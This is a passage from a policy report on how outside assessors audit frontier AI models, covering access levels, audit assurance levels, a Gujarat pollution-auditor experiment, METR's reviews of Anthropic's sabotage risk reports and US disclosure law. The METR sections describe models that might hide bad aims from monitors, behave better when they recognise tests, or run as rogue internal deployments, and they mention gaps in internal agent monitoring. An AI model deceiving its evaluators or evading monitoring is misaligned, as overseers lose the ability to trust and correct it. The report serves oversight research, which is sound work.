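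The scaling is very rough. It converts the 40 people who audit nuclear cybersecurity into an estimate of 1,250 to 2,000 for AI, and the 1,200 who audit medical devices into an estimate of 100 to 200. Stein and colleagues also describe how regulators divide the work today but do not measure whether the division succeeds. The American aviation regulator had access on demand and more auditing staff than any other American regulator in their comparison, yet it still approved the 737 MAX.

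## Whether independent assessors can use the information and report it honestly

The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX suggests that giving an assessor a developer's records achieves little unless the assessor can interpret them and is willing to report what it finds. The delegation model accounted for lack of skill through e, the error that remains after an assessor studies the records, but it assumed the assessor was honest.

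### Why outsiders may misread a model

One objection is that independent assessors lack the skill to use the information, because a developer's engineers have know-how they cannot write down, such as how to tell a model's real limits from the effects of a badly run test. Developers also have far more computing power, which matters when a test requires running an AI agent for hours, many times over. Their staff may also have used a model for months before an assessor first sees it.

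The shortage of time is the easiest limit on outside assessors to measure. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that automated tests take a few days, manual attempts to bring out a model's abilities take one to two weeks, and full testing by subject experts can take several weeks. A week therefore allows for little more than the automated tests. AISI also thought the science was too young for anyone to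 certify a model as safe.

Hurried testing is more likely to miss a danger than to exaggerate one, so a model tends to look safer when its assessors can do less.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep the window short. In the opening section's example, a three-month delay costs the developer $100 million, or roughly $30 million for 20 business days if the cost builds up evenly. The assessor's fee is small by comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit. An assessor could avoid the delay by testing an earlier version while the developer finishes the model, but the version that goes on sale may then differ from the one it tested.

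### What different kinds of access allow

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an assessor needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They divide model access into three kinds.

With black-box access, an assessor can send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. The developer may also switch off safety filters or supply a version that does not refuse harmful requests, so that the assessor can see capabilities that filters and refusals would otherwise hide. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets the assessor train the model further on chosen data. With white-box access, the assessor can inspect and alter the model's internal activity directly.

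Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An assessor who can only collect answers has a 61% chance of missing it in 500 attempts, and needs about 3,000 attempts to cut that chance to 5%. An assessor who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear, but only if they already know which answer to look for. When they don't, training the model further helps, because it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses.

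Charnock and colleagues combine the three elements into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Time | What an assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Standing instructions to the model, topics in its training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses |
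| AL2 | Grey-box | Methods behind the internal tests, settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | How capable the model is, and how well its safeguards resist targeted attacks |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days | The best available estimate of the model's upper limits, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

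They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. By this standard, a week of black-box access does not meet even the lowest level, and finding no problems in that week is weak evidence of safety.

AL2 looks achievable. Companies have at times let outsiders train their models further or see the probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards and details of how they work. The case for AL3 is less certain. White-box methods have uncovered hidden behaviour in models that anyone can download, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model.

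More time, information or access to a model rarely makes up for a lack of the others. An assessor with only a week cannot read a thousand pages of internal results. If an assessor can only send the model prompts, even a complete description of its training data will not reliably reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. But more access sometimes saves time. An assessor who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs needs fewer attempts to get a precise result.

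### Borrowing the developer's skill

An assessor can learn some of what it doesn't know by questioning the people who built the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, partly to check whether the company makes decisions the way its written policies require. Interviews can also reveal doubts that nobody put in a report. Several Boeing employees knew about the test pilot's slow reaction to MCAS, and an outsider who asked them might have learned of it.

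Secondments, in which a company lends an engineer to the assessor, would transfer more skill but create a conflict of interest, because the engineer either expects to return to the company under review or comes from a competitor that would like to see its secrets. Former employees are a better source, although many still own shares they cannot easily sell. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company, while people who recently worked there could do narrow technical jobs for the auditor and disclose their shareholdings.

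No single organisation needs all the skills for an audit. A lead auditor can hire biologists or computer-security testers for part of the work and take responsibility for the whole. A large accounting firm, which knows how to examine a company's records, could work with a small group that knows how to test models. But AI specialists are scarce, so a law that suddenly required many audits might lead to bad ones.

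Having the developer run a test that the assessor designed, an option from the opening section, also solves the shortage of computing power. The assessor should fix the questions and the pass mark in advance so that the developer can't choose a flattering measure. But the developer will then have seen the questions and could train later models on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to do this, and suggest planting recognisable dummy data among the questions so that an assessor can later detect a breach.

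The developer's staff might also make a half-hearted attempt. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains a partial answer. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that METR's access and information were good enough to match the best performance anyone had seen from the model inside the company. Even an engineer who cannot explain how to get the best out of a model can state whether somebody has got more out of it than the assessor did. The statement is only an assurance, but the company's records could later prove it false.

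These methods weaken the best argument for self-assessment, which is that the further a developer's knowledge exceeds the assessor's, the more of it gets lost when the developer passes it on. They also take up the time of the developer's busy, expensive engineers. Charnock and colleagues think standard terms and a single contact person at each company would reduce this burden.

### What an assessor still takes on trust

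Even a skilled assessor has to trust some of what a company tells it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much of the company's information the assessor has to take on trust. The levels apply to audits of a company's safety practices as well as its models.

| Level | Typical length | What the assessor takes on trust | What it can miss | Rough cost |
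|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of the company's statements | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the areas it sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | Undisclosed models, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
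| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

After three weeks, an auditor at AAL-1 might conclude that it had found no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads records of the company's decisions, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. These checks should catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

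The upper levels are meant to catch companies that set out to deceive. For AAL-3, an auditor has to establish that the company has not secretly trained a large model. This requires an account of how the company used its computing power and unforgeable records of each training run. For AAL-4, the hardware would have to produce proof of what it had been running, and inspectors would take apart sample chips to look for tampering. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, because the necessary technology and organisations did not exist. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

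For now, no audit can rule out determined fraud, so regulators still need penalties and whistleblowers. But this is a poor argument for self-certification, because self-certification makes the public take on trust everything an AAL-1 auditor takes on trust, plus the test results.

A correct finding can also mislead if readers apply it too widely. An audit of a tightly controlled public product doesn't cover a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. A finding can go out of date within days if the company connects the model to a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to list the conditions its conclusion depends on, and to lapse when those conditions change.

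### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A skilled assessor may still distort its findings to keep a client. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. For the plants in the study, a private auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the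 study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
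- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced and typically took place about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

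Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated auditors' readings at plants that had stayed under the old system. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as meeting the limit for particles in chimney smoke, and 73% as falling in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

Under the new system, the share of false reports was about 80% lower, at roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported violations more often at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Some cheating persisted, as 39% of particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

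The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, mostly because they released less water pollution. Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and giving the most extreme readings less weight shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

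The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions in response to honest reports, probably because the regulator was most likely to act against them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They also doubt that each part would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks, and higher pay without checks would be extra profit for the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about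 $1,300 and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people checking them.

### Applying the lesson to AI assessors

AI developers also choose their assessors. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and assessors usually negotiate a confidential contract for each assessment, and that developers can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Sometimes the public never learns who the assessor was.

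An assessor that charges no fee can still depend on a developer. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have given it access to models and free use of them. A group that studies frontier models needs this access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that can provide it.

The Gujarat reforms would need some adjustment, because random assignment is difficult when only a handful of organisations can do the job and a new assessor needs months to get to know a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such markets. A regulator could, for instance, pick an assessor from an approved list and keep it at one developer for three years. A central fund is simpler, since a levy on developers could pay for it.

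A second team could back-check an assessor by repeating a random fifth of its tests on a stored copy of the same model, which, unlike a factory's emissions, does not change between visits. But two honest teams can get different results if one is better at bringing out a model's abilities, so a bonus for agreement would encourage assessors to stick to standard tests. It would be safer to penalise an assessor only when the second team finds a dangerous ability that a competent team should have found the first time.

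The penalty for a false report has to be large compared with the value of a satisfied client. Suppose a falsely lenient report would win an assessor another contract worth $500,000, and a second team checks one report in five and exposes 80% of the false ones it checks. The chance of exposure is 16%, so honesty pays only if exposure would cost the assessor more than about $3.1 million. Losing its licence might cost a busy firm that much, but refunding a single fee would not.

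Concern for their reputation may already keep auditors honest to some extent. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have more reason to protect their reputation in a market with few firms, as in AI, but add that American experience shows this is not enough without oversight. The effect found in Gujarat may not be the same size in AI, because auditors there measured known pollutants against fixed limits, while AI has few agreed limits. But AI assessors have the same incentive to please whoever controls their next contract.

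### What outside reviewers found in 2025 and 2026

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show in unusual detail what an outside assessor can do. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage its developer or users in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR spent about ten weeks reviewing the report and saw the unredacted text, a critical review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, samples of test data and Anthropic's answers to METR's list of assumptions.

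Anthropic had removed details of how it filtered data, trained models and improved them between generations. METR thought these redactions were reasonable because publishing the details would have helped competitors and added little to public understanding. But it asked Anthropic to summarize the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and Anthropic added some details to the public version.

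The most revealing episode concerned the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. Training that penalises a model for what it writes there may teach it to hide its intentions. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's request led to this correction even though METR knew much less about the model than Anthropic did.

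METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but it objected to some of the reasoning. It thought the model might pursue bad aims without writing them down, and might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the new model. METR also wanted to check for misstatements by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list of assumptions. It had interviewed one by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. Although the review was long and included internal documents, METR relied on the company's word to a degree that seems closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2.

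The two sides had a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the review before publication. It made no changes, according to METR.

Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) broadly accepted them, though METR thought Anthropic could have published some of one passage with little harm. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time it had two major objections. Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model behaved better when it recognised a test, and its main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own staff. METR was uncertain about one of the report's four central claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.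 It also said it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private. Some answers led METR to drop or soften an objection, while others revealed weaknesses, such as methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed. Readers of the public report cannot see these answers and have to trust METR's account of them. The same problem can arise without redactions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI systems automating research, it found no specific redactions to comment on, but the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

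METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion on sabotage both times, and a sceptic might compare this to Gujarat's auditors, who kept finding plants just within the limit. Unlike those auditors, METR published its objections. But nobody has back-checked its work, so outsiders cannot tell whether a different team with the same documents would have agreed. Paying a second team to review one of these reports would be a cheap test.

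METR has also published less comfortable findings. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, based on three weeks of tests by METR with deep access. METR lists a similar exercise at Anthropic among its publications.

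Work of this kind still depends on the developers' consent. Companies in the spring exercise could redact material and could withdraw without the public finding out, and METR says the exercise did not amount to robust accountability. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

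## Trade secrets, security and constitutional limits on disclosure

Disclosing more than developers now volunteer has three main drawbacks. Rivals may learn trade secrets, attackers may steal a model or exploit dangerous findings, and tests may lose their value once a developer has seen them. In the delegation model, all three are part of c, the burden of obtaining and checking the developer's records. Their severity depends on whether the information goes to the public, a regulator, or an assessor legally bound to keep it secret.

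### Who learns what

Developers' methods are worth a lot to their rivals. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead needs about 35% of the computing power its rival needs for the same performance.

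Much of what a safety assessor needs is less sensitive. A rival could learn almost nothing about how to train a model from its score on a test of whether it can help with biological weapons. Secrecy and safety assessment conflict most over training data, because how a developer chose and filtered its data can be both a commercial secret and the best evidence of what the model has learned. Some motives for secrecy deserve little sympathy. A developer may want to hide its use of copyrighted data, or to obscure which version of a model it submitted for testing so that it can sell a different one, as Bucknall and colleagues note.

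Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be the most damaging because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. But a disclosure duty does not require anyone to publish or file the weights. An assessor who needs them can work on the developer's servers.

Descriptions of safety measures are harder to classify. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* separates alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations by users or the model. Describing an alignment practice rarely reveals a specific weakness, but a detailed account of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Sharing those details with a trusted tester can improve security. British and American government testers found several ways around unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's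 filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

Information held by regulators can be stolen too. In December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and obtained documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, some of which later appeared online.

| Cost | Publication | Filing with a regulator | Inspection by a bound assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of trade secrets | Rivals can read whatever the developer publishes | Rivals learn them only if the regulator leaks or releases them | Rivals learn them only if the assessor leaks them |
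| Theft and misuse | Attackers can read about safeguards and dangerous findings | The regulator's files become another target | Small if nothing leaves the developer's servers |
| Spoiled tests | Every developer can train on published questions | Small, if the developer files results from its own tests | The developer can see the assessor's questions if it hosts the test |

Inspection on the developer's servers protects the developer's secrets best, but it gives the assessor's tests little protection.

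### What developers can publish safely

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* picks out four facts about internally used models that would tell outsiders a lot at little risk to the company:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- broadly how the models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safety measures apply to them
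- what share of changes to its systems for training frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.

A rival could not build a model from any of these. Other facts are sensitive only for a while. Disclosing how a new internal model relates to older ones could reveal a training run well before release, so the paper suggests telling regulators first and the public after a short delay.

Publishing some facts could harm the public as well as the developer. If a company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up their own research. The paper recommends publishing a summary without exact amounts, or giving the figures only to regulators and third parties bound by confidentiality.

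The paper acknowledges that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic when a false statement could be worth $100 million and the maximum state fine for a first violation is $1 million. A public summary is more credible if an assessor has compared it with the full records.

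The paper also suggests that reviewers could agree to keep embarrassing findings about a company's governance confidential, because developers would then cooperate more. This may be worthwhile for an assessor, but it protects the company's reputation rather than a trade secret. Customers and investors who might have pressed for improvements would not hear about the problem.

### How pesticide makers share safety data

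US pesticide law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use one firm's safety data to assess a rival's product, and makes the rival pay for using it. A company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it and support its application with test data. The Supreme Court noted that Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. A later applicant with a similar product could avoid most of that expense if the EPA relied on Monsanto's studies.

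Under amendments that Congress passed in 1978, a company that submits data on a new active ingredient gets ten years of exclusive use. From then until the fifteenth year, the EPA may rely on the data to assess a rival's application if the rival offers to pay. If the two companies cannot agree on a price, either can start binding arbitration, and a data owner that refuses to take part loses its claim to payment. After fifteen years the rival pays nothing. The EPA can use the data without showing the rival the studies.

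Congress also let the public request most health, safety and environmental data. The EPA generally has to withhold manufacturing processes and certain details of inert ingredients, but it may disclose them if necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk of injury. It may not give data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. Officials who wrongfully disclose secrets face criminal penalties.

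In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether the government's use or disclosure of it was a taking depended mainly on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
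|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data designated as trade secrets | Yes, if arbitration did not cover the loss |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years' exclusive use, then payment until year 15, with public access to most safety data | No |

The Court reasoned that a company that knows the conditions and submits data to gain the benefits of registration cannot claim a taking when the agency applies them. The conditions must be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Even for data from the middle period, Monsanto could only seek compensation afterwards and could not get an order blocking the scheme. Because a government that promises secrecy and breaks that promise may owe compensation, AI laws should state, before developers hand over any data, who may use it and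 what the government may publish.

Later courts have limited how far governments can rely on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients to the state and allowed the state to publish them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that Monsanto had received a licence to sell dangerous chemicals in exchange for its data, and refused to extend that reasoning to the sale of raisins. Frontier AI models may be more like dangerous chemicals than raisins, but most developers do not need a licence, so a state cannot cite one as the benefit they receive for their data.

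Data compensation could work for AI where several companies build on the same model. If a thorough set of tests costs $3 million, ten companies running it separately would spend $30 million in total. If they split the cost of one set equally, each would pay $300,000. Each company would still have to test its own modifications, because further training can change a model's capabilities. Compensation also makes up only for commercial losses, so it cannot undo the harm if attackers learn a safeguard's weak point.

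### When a disclosure law compels speech

The First Amendment limits laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them, and how strictly a court reviews such a law depends on what the company has to say. The government can most easily require companies to state uncontroversial facts about a product, so long as the duty is justified and not unduly burdensome. Other rules about commercial speech usually face an intermediate test and must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Laws that compel speech on contested public questions face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

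A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and the attorney general had to publish the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these rules probably compelled non-commercial speech, because a company that defines hate speech or misinformation takes a position on a political controversy. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and concluded that the rules would probably fail it. It suggested that California could instead have asked companies whether they moderated a given category, without making them define it in a public report.

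xAI is now challenging AB 2013, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them and whether it used synthetic data. The duty reaches back to systems released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

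In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's training data disclosure law against xAI while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the required summaries of training data were probably commercial speech, since they help customers choose between products. xAI argued that the state was trying to influence its models' viewpoints by exposing the data behind them, but he found nothing in the statute to support this. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win under intermediate scrutiny, but not a likelihood. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the state demands more disclosure than it needs.

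xAI also says the law takes its trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal any. A developer can say that it filters its data without describing a new filtering method. The retroactive part of the law is harder to defend, because a company cannot go back and decide not to release a model in 2022. Hattingh expects California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer from such challenges, since they concern catastrophic risks and exempt trade secrets.

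The summaries published so far support these doubts. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists broad categories of sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and says it began collecting around 2018. xAI maintains that even a partial account of sources could show rivals what to collect. A summary as general as OpenAI's gives rivals little to copy, but it would also give a safety assessor little help.

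The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. According to Popular AI, the appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, and the lower court has paused the rest of the case. For now, developers still have to publish their summaries.

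A ruling on climate reports, also from November 2026, may indicate which disclosures the Ninth Circuit will let states require. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If the court is more willing to let states compel measured facts than forecasts, a law requiring AI developers to disclose test results could be more likely to survive than one requiring their opinion about the risk of catastrophe.

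### Why confidential filing may be easier to defend

In *Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the owner of a trade secret loses it by disclosing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Filing with a regulator that has such a duty preserves the secret. A confidential report also does not force a company to deliver a message to its customers, and companies have long had to give regulators information in tax returns and drug applications.

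Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators could serve part of the public interest behind AB 2013. A developer challenging compulsory publication could argue that the state should have chosen this less intrusive method. The argument is weaker when a law aims to inform consumers, because they cannot compare products using information that only regulators see.

Constitutional limits still apply when disclosures are confidential, however. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the reports would have been confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities file the names of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the names secret,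 but nearly 2,000 of the filings had ended up on its website.

The first case was about opinions on harmful content, and the second was about people's freedom to support a cause privately. A log of an AI safety test usually raises neither issue. A duty to file such logs therefore seems safer from constitutional challenge than a duty to write an essay on a model's potential harm to society, even if only the regulator reads the essay.

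### Protecting the developer and the assessor

Most methods for protecting secrets during an assessment were designed to protect only the developer's. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The assessor may need the model's weights or training details. The developer may want to monitor the assessor's work to check that the assessor stays within agreed limits and keeps the data secure, but this monitoring could reveal the test questions.

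A test loses its value once its questions leak into a model's training data, and questions about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous to publish. Knowing the test method can also help a company cheat. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise the US emissions test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and to reduce pollution only during the test. AI developers could cheat without such software, because they usually know when an assessor is testing their model and they control the system throughout.

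Assessors usually reach a closed model through an interface that the developer runs. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store what they send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an assessor could verify it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

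In an on-site review, the assessor reads files or runs tests on the developer's premises and leaves without copies of the documents or weights. This prevents most leaks, but the developer can see which files the assessor opens and which questions the assessor asks. Without copies, the assessor may also struggle to defend a disputed finding, and a second team cannot easily check the work.

Limits on copying reduce the number of places a secret can leak from. If each organisation holding a document has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 4% with two holders and 33% with twenty. But an assessor can sometimes learn secrets without copying a file. Researchers have shown that a model's output probabilities, which come with grey-box access, can reveal details of its internal structure. Bucknall and colleagues suggest forbidding assessors by contract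 from extracting these details, or perhaps detecting attempts from the pattern of queries. Someone would then have to monitor the queries, which could again expose the test.

An assessor can also split its team so that no single person could take everything to a rival. One group might see the training methods while another designs the tests. Merging companies use similar "clean teams" to handle each other's pricing data before a deal closes. But splitting the team might leave no one with all the relevant information. At Boeing, the engineer who approved the MCAS redesign did not know what the test pilot had found.

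Redaction works better when the developer has to justify each cut to someone who has read the full text, as Anthropic did with METR. The public still has to rely on that reader's account of what the redacted passages contain.

Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's model weights and the assessor's test questions. An enclave is a sealed part of a chip that can run a program without letting the machine's owner read the data inside. Each side could load its own material, and only the score would come out. In an early demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the enclave could run only benchmark tests, and the assessor had to know the model's architecture. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker. An enclave that releases only a score is poorly suited to the open-ended probing that reveals unexpected abilities.

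A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, would let a developer prove that a particular model got a particular score without revealing the model's weights. It would stop the developer from inventing the result or secretly using another model, but would not show that the test was good. Bucknall and colleagues examine two auditing schemes of this kind, and both also assume that the developer can see the whole audit. In 2025 the researchers knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a developer was not recording an assessor's queries.

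A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the test and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and a dishonest or careless intermediary could expose both sides' secrets.

As a much simpler protection, a developer could give each version of its model an arbitrary identification number, which would let outsiders match the tested version to the one on sale without learning how it works. Someone would have to check the number, since a dishonest developer could reuse it for a different version. An assessor could also write new questions for every test and compare the results with scores on older questions of equal difficulty. If a model answers 80 of 100 old questions correctly but only 60 of 100 new ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the old questions have probably leaked.

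Keeping tests secret from developers can also make them less effective. After ARC (now METR) audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give assessors more access and information, even if the assessors then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. A compromise would be to keep the first round of tests secret, then run a second round with different questions and help from the developer's engineers.

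Because access is voluntary, assessors currently have little power to insist on such terms. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted legal duty could reverse this imbalance and seriously weaken model security. A law could reduce that risk by letting the developer keep the weights on its own servers and letting a regulator decide whether the assessor's access is sufficient.

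## What AI laws make developers hand over, and to whom

A disclosure duty does little unless the law also specifies who reads the full records and who decides whether they show that a model is safe enough. The AI laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 differ on both points. The FRONTIER bill has two rows below because it treats the biggest companies separately.

| Regime | Must the developer test? | What it hands over | Who sees the unredacted version | Who judges | Against whose standard |
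|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) and New York (RAISE Act) | Only as its own framework says | Framework and model reports to the public, incident reports to the state | Nobody outside the company has a right to | The developer | The developer's |
| Illinois (SB 315), from 2028 | Only as its own framework says | The same, plus a yearly audit report | The auditor | The auditor, on compliance only | The act's rules and the developer's framework |
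| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for the most capable models | Technical documents on request, and full model reports from companies that signed the Code | The European Commission | The developer, unless the Commission steps in | General duties in the Act, with risk limits the developer sets |
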